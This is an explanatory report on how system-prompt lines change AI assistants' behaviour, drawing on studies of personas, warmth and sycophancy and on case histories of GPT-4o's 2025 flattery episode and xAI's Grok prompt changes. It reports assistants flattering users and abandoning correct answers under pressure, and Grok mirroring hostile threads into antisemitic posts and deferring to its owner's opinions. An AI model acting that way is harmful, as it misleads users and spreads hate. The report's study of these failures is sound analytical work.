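They compared this with three repairs that alter the model itself. Steering shifts the numbers inside the model in a direction associated with the other trait. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers written under the two-trait prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer those answers over ones written under the original prompt.

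| Repair | Change in the other trait, in the desired direction | Change in the requested trait | Other trait ended on the desired side of 50% | Requested trait fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the trait to the prompt | +28.5 points | −13.5 points | 87.5% of pairs | 12.5% of pairs |
| Steering | +19.2 points | −21.9 points | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| DPO | +29.8 points | −26.9 points | 50.0% | 58.3% |
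| SFT | +26.6 points | −22.1 points | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The first row covers all eight models, and the other rows cover only the six with public weights. For those six, the published figures imply that changing the prompt raised the win rate on the other trait by about 32 points and lowered it on the requested trait by about 17. Changing the prompt still gave the best overall balance. Both kinds of training used answers produced with the two-trait prompt, so neither was likely to lead to a better combination. Training could also go too far. In the example of the student's assignment, the DPO-trained model adopted the language of a school office and stated that the deadline was firm, although it had not been given that information.

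The trade-off isn't inevitable. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in everyday conversation, adding "professional" to an instruction to be "friendly" raised its win rate on professionalism from 36 to 81 percent and on friendliness from 70 to 83 percent. The model could evidently do both, but "friendly" alone hadn't prompted it to. Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, seemed to have trouble separating two traits. Its win rate on impartiality fell from 75 to 39 percent when it was told to be impartial but not professional, perhaps because it expresses impartiality largely through a formal tone.

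One of the 16 side effects had disappeared on the new messages before any repair. An instruction to be professional had seemed to make GPT-5-mini more empathetic, but its win rate on empathy was now 46 percent. The most striking results out of many are likely to be partly luck, so a team should confirm a side effect on fresh conversations before adding another word to fix it. The added word may also have side effects, and the researchers tracked only two traits at a time in these repairs.

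### Expert roles

Many system prompts assign the model a role, such as an experienced cardiologist. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table compares answers without a role to answers under the role an automatic selector chose as most suitable from a set of 38.

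| Quality | No role | Selected expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 |
| Average of all six | 4.390 | 4.382 |

The role made answers deeper but less clear by similar amounts, so the overall average barely changed. It raised the average slightly for people seeking advice, from 4.376 to 4.403, and lowered it for people who wanted something explained, from 4.435 to 4.319. Answers under the selected roles were much longer, which could account for part of both changes. But Gemma's expert answers seemed less efficient even at matched length, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

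Roles can also affect whether an answer is correct. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert roles on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a very short expert description and 66.3 percent with a long one. For example, when asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a role. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine combinations that total less than 3, but there is only one.

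A different role, safety monitor, raised the share of attacks the model refused from 53.2 to 70.9 percent on one benchmark. Models tuned more heavily to follow system prompts showed larger gains in safety and larger losses on MMLU. The paper's explanation is that a role strengthens behaviour learned in instruction training, such as refusing or following a format, and interferes with facts learned earlier. This fits the MMLU and safety results better than it fits the paper's other test, where expert roles lowered scores for coding and mathematics but raised them for reasoning and science, which surely depend on earlier learning too.

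### Personality instructions

Instructions about manner also change the personality a reader would perceive, both in single replies and over whole conversations. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another model. Some prompts told GPT-5.2 to express itself emotionally and others rationally. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's personality on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology.

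In casual English chat, the emotional style made GPT-5.2 seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The rational style made it seem more conscientious but less extraverted and less open. Style accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in perceived conscientiousness, compared with about 7 percent for an explicit instruction to be conscientious. This comparison is tilted towards style, because one style raised perceived conscientiousness and the other lowered it, while the explicit instruction only raised it. Even so, an instruction about tone can evidently affect how conscientious an assistant seems more than an instruction to be conscientious does.

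Personality instructions also affect test scores. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, placed descriptions of extreme personalities in the system prompt. Three models given the low-conscientiousness description scored 20 to 40 points lower on safety tests and substantially lower on MMLU. This is weak evidence of a side effect, because the description included "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", and the models may have answered badly because they were following it.

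The result for extraversion is more informative because sociability has no obvious connection with factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, prompting for high extraversion lowered scores by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3. General knowledge scores hardly changed. The researchers used only one style of wording, a long string of adjectives each preceded by "extremely", so part of the drop could come from the unusual prompt.

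### Warmth, agreement and accuracy

The clearest evidence that a request about tone can make answers less accurate comes from requests for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gave three models system prompts asking for warmer answers. When users stated a false belief along with their question, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 points in Llama-70b. The drops varied between models and tests and were generally smaller than those from training models to be warm.

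The training experiments help explain why warmth and error go together. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy, and trained five models on the results. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same answers did not cause a similar increase. The warm rewrites were meant to change only the models' tone, but they apparently taught the models other behaviors too.

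Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often comes with softened truths and a reluctance to contradict. They also suggest that people who rated answers during earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Either would teach a model to associate kindness with agreement, and a single word in a system prompt could activate that association. Lines against flattery try to break it (see "Telling an assistant to flatter less or preach less").

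The association may depend on the examples a model has learned from. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that training for warmth also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. They reduced this problem with examples in which disagreeable users received warm, calming replies. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in refusals in their safety test, so the effect probably varies with the training data or the kind of attack. If training examples can combine warmth with firmness, a prompt author might get some of the same benefit by explicitly describing that combination, though neither study tested this.

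The effect of an agreeable personality also depends on what it replaces. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 character descriptions and thousands of opinions to agree or disagree with. In nine models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model's plain assistant scored 0.36 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1. Its characters averaged 0.05, and 99.3 percent of them scored below the plain assistant.

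These scores came from automatic keyword matching, which could miss unusually worded agreement. If the scores are roughly right, adding an agreeable character to a plain Llama assistant would probably make it less sycophantic, but replacing a blunt character with that agreeable one would make it more sycophantic.

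## Telling an assistant to flatter less or preach less

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or praising them to please them, at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant might accept a false claim because the user believes it, or give a weak essay a glowing review. Preaching, nearly the opposite fault, means moralizing, warning or correcting when nobody asked. Companies have written system prompt lines against both habits, but each habit resembles something useful. A model that stops giving in to users may also stop accepting their corrections, and a model that stops lecturing may leave out a warning somebody needed.

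Companies have good reasons to want less flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that sycophancy can reinforce false beliefs about health and money, and can undermine trust when a model drops an accurate answer because a user challenged it. Simon Willison, a software developer, told the magazine that people might make important decisions based on advice "that was really just meant to make them feel good".

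### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

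At first the system prompt seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be warm but honest, be direct, avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" and stay professional.

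Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the old wording was not the cause of the flattery, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem began. The wording could still plausibly produce flattery, since matching the mood of somebody excited about a bad business plan means being excited about the plan. The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the old model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that the release included new model weights as well as a new prompt.

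OpenAI mainly blames training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

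This makes training the main cause, but it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. The old line might have been harmless with the earlier model and made the flattery worse with the new one. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test each model with each prompt, and it doesn't report such a test in either of its accounts. OpenAI says that the new prompt quickly mitigated much of the damage, but the new line could have reduced the flattery even if the old line hadn't caused it.

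The new prompt also dropped the instructions to show curiosity and keep the conversation natural, and added instructions to be direct and professional. Since these traits affect one another (see "Why asking for one trait changes others"), the changes probably altered ChatGPT's tone even in conversations where it had not been flattering anyone. OpenAI began replacing the model within a day, which left little chance to observe this.

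### Pressure and evidence

A model should normally keep a correct answer when a user disagrees without giving evidence, but it should change its answer when the user supplies a reference that exposes a mistake. A test that measures only the response to unsupported disagreement would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates. The model first answered a question by itself, then received either a message suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether it was sure, or a note with evidence for the right answer.

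yielding rate = (correct answers abandoned under pressure) / (all initially correct answers)

updating rate = (wrong answers corrected after evidence) / (all initially wrong answers)

A good model rarely abandons correct answers under pressure (a low yielding rate) and often corrects wrong ones after seeing evidence (a high updating rate). In tests of four small open-weight models on four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5 percent of its correct answers and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1 percent and still corrected 53.7 percent, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence.

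Correcting a model that already yielded too much was harder. Using DPO, the preference training described in the previous section, to teach models to keep correct answers under pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but nine of those 12 also counted as a loss of updating. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points and its updating rate by 53.7. On questions about obscure people and works, the same method lowered yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6. The training increased yielding on all four question sets for Qwen3-8B, which had less of a problem to begin with.

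Training for both skills together helped, but the models still failed to improve on both in seven of the 16 combinations. Supervised fine-tuning and steering produced similar trade-offs.

Ma and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside the models. They estimated how much each component's response to the user's message shifted the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. On one set of questions, they listed the 50 most influential neurons for yielding and the 50 most influential for updating. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. The equivalent lists of 50 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, had 26 to 35 in common.

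The two kinds of message also moved the models' internal activity in similar directions. The similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some of this similarity probably comes from receiving any follow-up message, because the researchers made both measurements by comparing conversations that had a follow-up with ones that had none.

Another experiment offers stronger evidence that sycophancy is linked to accepting valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, set 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, choosing them only for their role in sycophancy. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way to users in 37.5 percent of test cases, down from 57.4 percent, and its general abilities barely changed. But it also accepted fewer valid corrections from sources described as reliable. Of 1,000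 weights chosen separately for their role in accepting claims from reliable sources, 30 to 39 percent were also among those chosen for sycophancy. The overlap with weights chosen for simple factual recall was about 1 percent.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the term "overcorrection bias" in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. A model whose sycophancy has been corrected too far rejects things the user got right, or stubbornly defends its own mistakes. They were describing fixes that retrain or edit a model, like those in the experiments above. A system prompt line doesn't change the weights, so its effects need to be tested separately.

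### Two prompts against sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also tested two system prompts, each a few sentences long. The gentle one tells the model to avoid being too agreeable, consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and point out problems gently. The assertive one tells it to put truth and useful disagreement above the user's approval, treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and not change an answer just because the user pushes back.

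The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. In the first three rows, lower is better.

| Test | Llama, no prompt | Llama, gentle | Llama, assertive | Qwen, no prompt | Qwen, gentle | Qwen, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way to a suggestion or doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| Gave way to pushback after answering | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
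| Gave way to a stated argument | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 57.7 | 52.4 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 62.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Positivity of feedback on users' material | 49.4 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 42.2 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

Both prompts reduced the fault they were written for, and the gentle one worked very well on Llama. It even beat the assertive prompt on pushback, which only the assertive prompt mentions. Neither helped much when the user attached an argument to a wrong answer, even though the arguments were nearly empty, such as a bare statement that the wording ruled out the other options. A model told to weigh claims on their merits can still accept a wrong answer when it comes with something that looks like a reason.

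In the accuracy rows, the gentle prompt lowered Llama's score by 21.1 points on MMLU and 25.2 on TriviaQA. Both consist of ordinary questions in which no user states a belief, so an instruction about agreeing with users is irrelevant to them. An evaluation suite that tested only sycophancy would have missed this side effect and rated the prompt a great success.

The models probably did not lose that much knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a similar but harder test, rose slightly under the same prompt, from 46.4 to 47.5 percent. The models may have treated the answer options as doubtful, as if a user had proposed them, or hedged in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The loss of accuracy also depended on the model, since the assertive prompt did little harm to Llama's MMLU score but lowered Qwen's by 15.5 points. Both models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones might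 not show the same loss.

The last row of the table is harder to judge. Less positive feedback is an improvement if the praise was undeserved, but the score doesn't show whether it was. The published percentages also imply that the test used only 22 arguments and 28 poems, along with 74 pieces of mathematics.

An instruction against one kind of sycophancy may not reduce another. With the gentle prompt, Llama explicitly validated the user in 97 percent of its personal advice, up from 88 percent, and Qwen did so in 98 percent, up from 96. The phrase "overly agreeable" apparently led the models to check facts and criticize work more, but not to stop telling people that their feelings and choices were fine. That is unfortunate, because validating users' doubts and impulses was one of GPT-4o's more worrying behaviors.

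### Losing useful corrections too

The two prompts mention only the user's claims. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the prompts also affected how a model responds to claims from experts, textbooks and tools. This time the tests included four recent models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family plus Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and was then given a claim supporting the right answer.

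The prompts made the models less willing to accept claims from both users and reliable sources. The two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87) in the four recent models. This correlation is based on few models and only two prompts, but because it comes from prompting alone, it is the most direct evidence here that a one-line instruction against sycophancy can make a current model more stubborn in general.

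The same pattern appears between models given no such prompt. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Sonnet 5 did (21 percent of the time versus 78 percent), but it also adopted the suggestion less often when it came from a more credible source (27 percent versus 98 percent).

Shapira and colleagues explain this by treating factual sycophancy as a mistake in weighing evidence, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's statement, even though it is weak evidence. To test whether a desire for approval was behind it, they told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the answers about as much as before. If they are right, a line that tells a model not to seek approval addresses only a small part of the problem, and a line that tells it to distrust what it reads in the conversation will also make it give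 less weight to good evidence.

### More uncertainty instead of more accuracy

A model can avoid agreeing with a false claim by giving the right answer or by saying that it doesn't know. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these outcomes in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". Some prompts included the answer the user believed, and others also told the model not to accommodate the user's view unless the proposition was true.

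When reasoning was switched off and the user was wrong, the added instruction changed 21.8 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9 percent of Doubao's to "Uncertain". The table shows the overall results before and after adding the instruction, as percentages of all answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct, user wrong | Incorrect, user wrong | Correct, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 51.7 → 54.4 | 26.8 → 26.0 | 57.0 → 55.9 |
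| Qwen | On | 56.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 33.5 | 71.0 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek | Off | 47.4 → 47.3 | 22.1 → 15.8 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| DeepSeek | On | 54.8 → 51.6 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 63.9 → 57.2 |
| Doubao | Off | 42.1 → 37.8 | 21.6 → 12.3 | 52.7 → 42.5 |
| Doubao | On | 63.0 → 58.5 | 31.1 → 31.5 | 73.1 → 69.5 |

The instruction reduced errors in five of the six settings when the user was wrong, but only Qwen became more accurate. Without reasoning, about a tenth of all DeepSeek's answers changed from correct to "Uncertain", but a similar number of other answers became correct, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A team that looked only at the average would have missed the loss of correct answers.

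When the user was right, accuracy fell in every setting. For Qwen with reasoning, this loss nearly cancels the gain. If *q* is the share of users whose stated belief is correct, then

change in accuracy = 7.2 × (1 − *q*) − 6.6 × *q*

This is positive only when *q* is below about 52 percent. If most users who volunteer an answer are right, the instruction makes this model less accurate overall.

The instruction arguably did what it was meant to do. Qwen with reasoning had been 14.9 points more accurate when the user was right than when the user was wrong, and the instruction cut that gap to 1.1 points, so the user's opinion barely affected its accuracy. This is better for someone who wants an independent check on a belief, because agreement from a model that agrees with everybody is uninformative. But whether the user was right or wrong, the accuracy of Doubao without reasoning fell below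 the 44.3 percent it had achieved when users stated no belief. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. When the user was wrong, Doubao avoided roughly two errors for every correct answer it lost, whereas it lost roughly two correct answers for every error it avoided when the user was right.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the sentence about not accommodating the user, because the longer prompt also included rules for choosing each label. One rule was to answer "Uncertain" if the model lacked confidence or reliable information. The shorter prompt offered the same label without that rule. The rule alone might account for much of the extra uncertainty, and running the longer prompt without it would show how much. Some of the uncertainty may also have been justified, since the models answered between 12.5 and 29.3 percent of the questions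 wrongly even when users expressed no belief.

### Lines against preaching

An instruction against flattery pushes a model to contradict people more, whereas one against preaching has the opposite effect. Anthropic has put both kinds in Claude's prompts. In 2024 it told Claude to skip openings such as "Certainly!" and "Absolutely!", and Willison (2024) took this as a hint that the underlying model behaved annoyingly. The October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added rules against caveats, according to a timeline by GitHub user jsynowiec. Another published line told Claude not to explain its refusals, because doing so seems preachy.

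Willison has suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before somebody told it to stop. On that reading, Claude lectured people often enough for Anthropic to step in. It's fair to object to such lectures. A detective novelist who asks how a poison works doesn't need a paragraph on why poisoning is wrong, and a long disclaimer can bury the answer to a simple question. People probably also stop reading warnings that appear under every answer, so removing the pointless ones could make the others more effective.

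The drawbacks depend on what the model counts as preaching, which may include explaining a refusal. Such an explanation is most valuable when the refusal is a mistake. Suppose a pharmacist asks how much of a medicine is dangerous and the model declines because it suspects self-harm. If it gives that reason, she can clear up the misunderstanding in one sentence. Otherwise, she has to guess whether the problem was the drug, the word "dangerous" or something else. Whoever wrote a line against explanations was presumably thinking of correct refusals, where an explanation adds little and sounds like a scolding.

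A refusal can be short and still contain a reason. The Claude Fable 5.1 prompt of September 2026 includes an example where a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude replies that this is Sonic, so it can't draw him, and offers an original character instead. In a note on the example, Anthropic praises Claude for declining "in a single sentence without explaining what made it recognizable", though the parent still learns why Claude declined. When Willison sent the same request to Fable 5.1, the reply copied the example almost word for word. This suggests that an example may control the form of a refusal more tightly than a general ban on preachiness does, at least for requests that closely resemble the example.

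Warnings are a harder case, because a useful warning and a sermon can look alike. If a user asks for cocktail recipes and mentions taking a prescribed sedative, a warning about the dangers of drinking is as unrequested as a comment on its morality. The Fable 5.1 prompt says that disclaimers and caveats should be brief, which permits the warning but encourages the model to keep it short. Its paragraph on illegal drugs, however, says that Claude "can and should" give life-saving information such as dangerous interactions and signs of overdose. Anthropic evidently wanted to protect those warnings, but that paragraph would not by itself protect one about alcohol and a prescribed sedative.

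None of the sycophancy experiments above tested a line against preaching, so they can't show how many reasons or warnings such a line removes. The study by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of what can happen when a model hedges less. With no user belief in the prompt, switching on Qwen's reasoning cut its "Uncertain" answers from 26.2 to 9.5 percent. Correct answers rose by 8.0 points and incorrect ones by 8.7, so about half of the lost uncertainty turned into errors. Doubao gained about two correct answers for each new error. Both models had extra reasoning to help them find the right answer. A line that only discouraged caveats wouldn't provide that help, so it could easily produce a worse ratio of correct answers to errors.

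Anthropic was more careful to specify what Claude should keep doing in a related line of the Fable 5.1 prompt about responding to rude users. The line rules out excessive apology and self-criticism, but it also tells Claude to acknowledge what went wrong and stay focused on the problem. A line against preachy refusals could likewise rule out moral commentary while still asking Claude to briefly give its reason for refusing.

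## Telling an assistant not to avoid controversial claims

Assistants often hedge or decline when people ask about divisive subjects, and some users see this as evasion or political bias. The obvious fix is a line telling the model not to avoid controversial claims. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave several versions of that line to its chatbot, Grok. Musk had complained for months that Grok's answers were too "woke". Grok replies publicly when a user tags @grok in a post on X, Musk's social network, so a bad answer can spread quickly.

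News reports often confuse the changes xAI made to Grok's prompt that year. The main ones were as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users found the line and xAI removed it |
| Mid-May | Someone made an unauthorised edit about one political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies |
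| About 6 July | xAI added public lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims | Users reported more right-wing answers |
| 7–8 July | A code change restored old instructions for about 16 hours | Grok posted antisemitic replies until xAI switched it off |
| 15 July | xAI told Grok 4 not to base its opinions on Musk's | xAI meant this to stop the model searching for his posts |

### "White genocide" in May

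In mid-May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. On 15 May, xAI said that an unauthorised edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

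This looks like overgeneralization, but xAI's description doesn't give the wording of the edit. Grok may have applied an instruction meant for questions about South Africa to other questions, or the instruction may not have been limited to any topic. The edit evidently controlled the subject of Grok's replies more than the opinion in them, since the baseball reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had described it as "imagined".

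According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, the prompts that xAI then published told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". That same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews, because it lacked "primary evidence". If the line was already active, an instruction meant to make Grok question newspapers may also have made it question the Holocaust, one of the best documented events in history, though the shared word is only weak evidence of this.

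### Media bias and politically incorrect claims

In early July, Grok's public system prompt included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from" politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. The new instructions may not explain that answer, because another user in the same exchange objected that the published prompts hadn't changed (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *No, Grok, No*).

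The New York Times later ran a more systematic test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using the prompts xAI had published at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

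If xAI wanted a general shift to the right, the roughly 14 of 41 answers that moved left are a large side effect. Chance could account for some of them unless the reporters asked each question many times. The test also compared whole prompts, so it can't show which line moved which answer. For example, on 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. Three days later, after xAI had changed several instructions and told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it said there were two. The line about the media may have caused this, but so may the other changes.

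The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions and found its answers much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the political slant. It is weaker evidence about what caused the antisemitic posts, because the reporters asked survey questions and did not recreate the X threads where Grok posted them.

### Sixteen hours in July

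At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplied instructions to the Grok bot on X. The change unexpectedly added instructions that the company had retired. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

The old instructions took effect when it was already morning in Poland. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shows Grok replying to Polish users with obscene insults about politicians, although its political replies had been neutral the day before. Later, an account named Cindy Steinberg posted a message celebrating the deaths of white children. Grok pointed to the account's Jewish-sounding surname and added an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual scenes about a real person.

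xAI published its explanation on 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines. It blamed three:

- a line saying that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- a line telling Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response
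- a line telling Grok to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep it engaging, without repeating what the post already said

The copy of xAI's statement in *groks instructies* lists eleven old instructions. xAI blamed three of them, two of which appeared under the heading "Formatting". It did not blame the line calling Grok "maximally based", slang for saying what one thinks regardless of disapproval, though someone checking the list for dangerous instructions would probably have picked that one. Nor did it blame the line calling Grok "extremely skeptical", which had also been in the prompt in May. If xAI was right, instructions about how to write a reply changed which opinions Grok expressed.

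### How a hostile thread could set the tone

xAI's explanation depends on what Grok reads before it replies. On X, that includes other people's posts as well as the question. In a hostile thread, an instruction to reflect the tone tells the model to be hostile too. A refusal or a neutral correction would clash with that tone and probably seem dull, so the instruction to be engaging works against both. The line about offending people removes another reason for restraint.

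According to xAI, the lines made Grok ignore its "core values" in some cases to engage the user, and reinforced any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Each bad reply could make the next one worse, since Grok's replies became part of the thread it was told to match. The same instructions might have produced only a chatty answer in a friendly thread about gardening, so a test using ordinary questions could have missed the problem.

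xAI didn't publish the results of its ablation. It did not report how many threads it replayed, how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line, or whether it removed the lines one at a time. Suppose that removing any one of the three would have stopped the hateful replies. The cause would then be an interaction, a subject taken up in "How instructions in the same prompt affect one another". If each line could produce them alone, removing one would have achieved little. xAI's statement is consistent with both possibilities.

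It's also unclear which other instructions were active. xAI says the code change "appended" the old instructions, so they probably ran alongside the public lines added a day or so earlier. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, notes that xAI removed the public line on politically incorrect claims from Grok 3 after the incident, apparently in response, although the company did not blame that line in its statement.

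Many accounts treat the two lines as one. Czopek, writing two days before xAI's explanation, understandably connected the posts with the public line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* appeared after the explanation but still described the old instruction in words close to the public line's. The Verge Today distinguishes them, and Willison found that the line about offending people was not in xAI's published prompt history. The difference matters because only the public line asked for substantiation. Blaming that line would imply that even a carefully qualified permission can lead to praise of Hitler, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

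xAI soon brought back a version of the public line that called for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It evidently still wanted Grok to make politically incorrect claims, with a stricter condition.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, and users soon noticed another odd habit. When Willison asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, demanding a one-word answer, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long answer with arguments for both sides.

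The system prompt that Willison obtained contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok did so when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July.

The prompt already told Grok to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, which might have contributed. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Max Read suggests from Grok's written reasoning that it counted Musk as one of its own stakeholders. If so, an instruction meant to make answers more balanced directed the model towards its owner. Removing the word "stakeholders" and repeating Willison's question would be an easy test, although the model could behave the same way without it.

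xAI's fix told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate line dealt with users who asked for its surname. Grok has none, so it had searched the web, found jokes about its recent behaviour and answered "MechaHitler". The new line, which Willison quotes, told it not to trust outside sources about its "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching in such cases.

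That line could easily have a side effect of its own. Someone who asks Grok why it posted antisemitic replies in July is asking about its behaviour, and news reports are a far better source on this than the model's own knowledge. Read literally, the line bars Grok from looking for them. It is unknown whether Grok applied the line that broadly.

xAI didn't expect the prompt to solve the whole problem. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports a developer's comment in the updated prompt saying that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works".

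### The dispute over the cause

xAI said that the cause of the July posts was "independent of the underlying language model". The strongest support for this is the timing, because the obscene Polish replies began within hours of the code change. The location fits too. Mowshowitz notes that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally while the public bot did not, and xAI says the change affected only the bot on X.

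Some evidence also suggests that Grok was copying the conversation around it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it, and Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts". It praised Hitler when users invited it to, then condemned him when others followed up. A model with a newly fixed ideology would probably have been more consistent.

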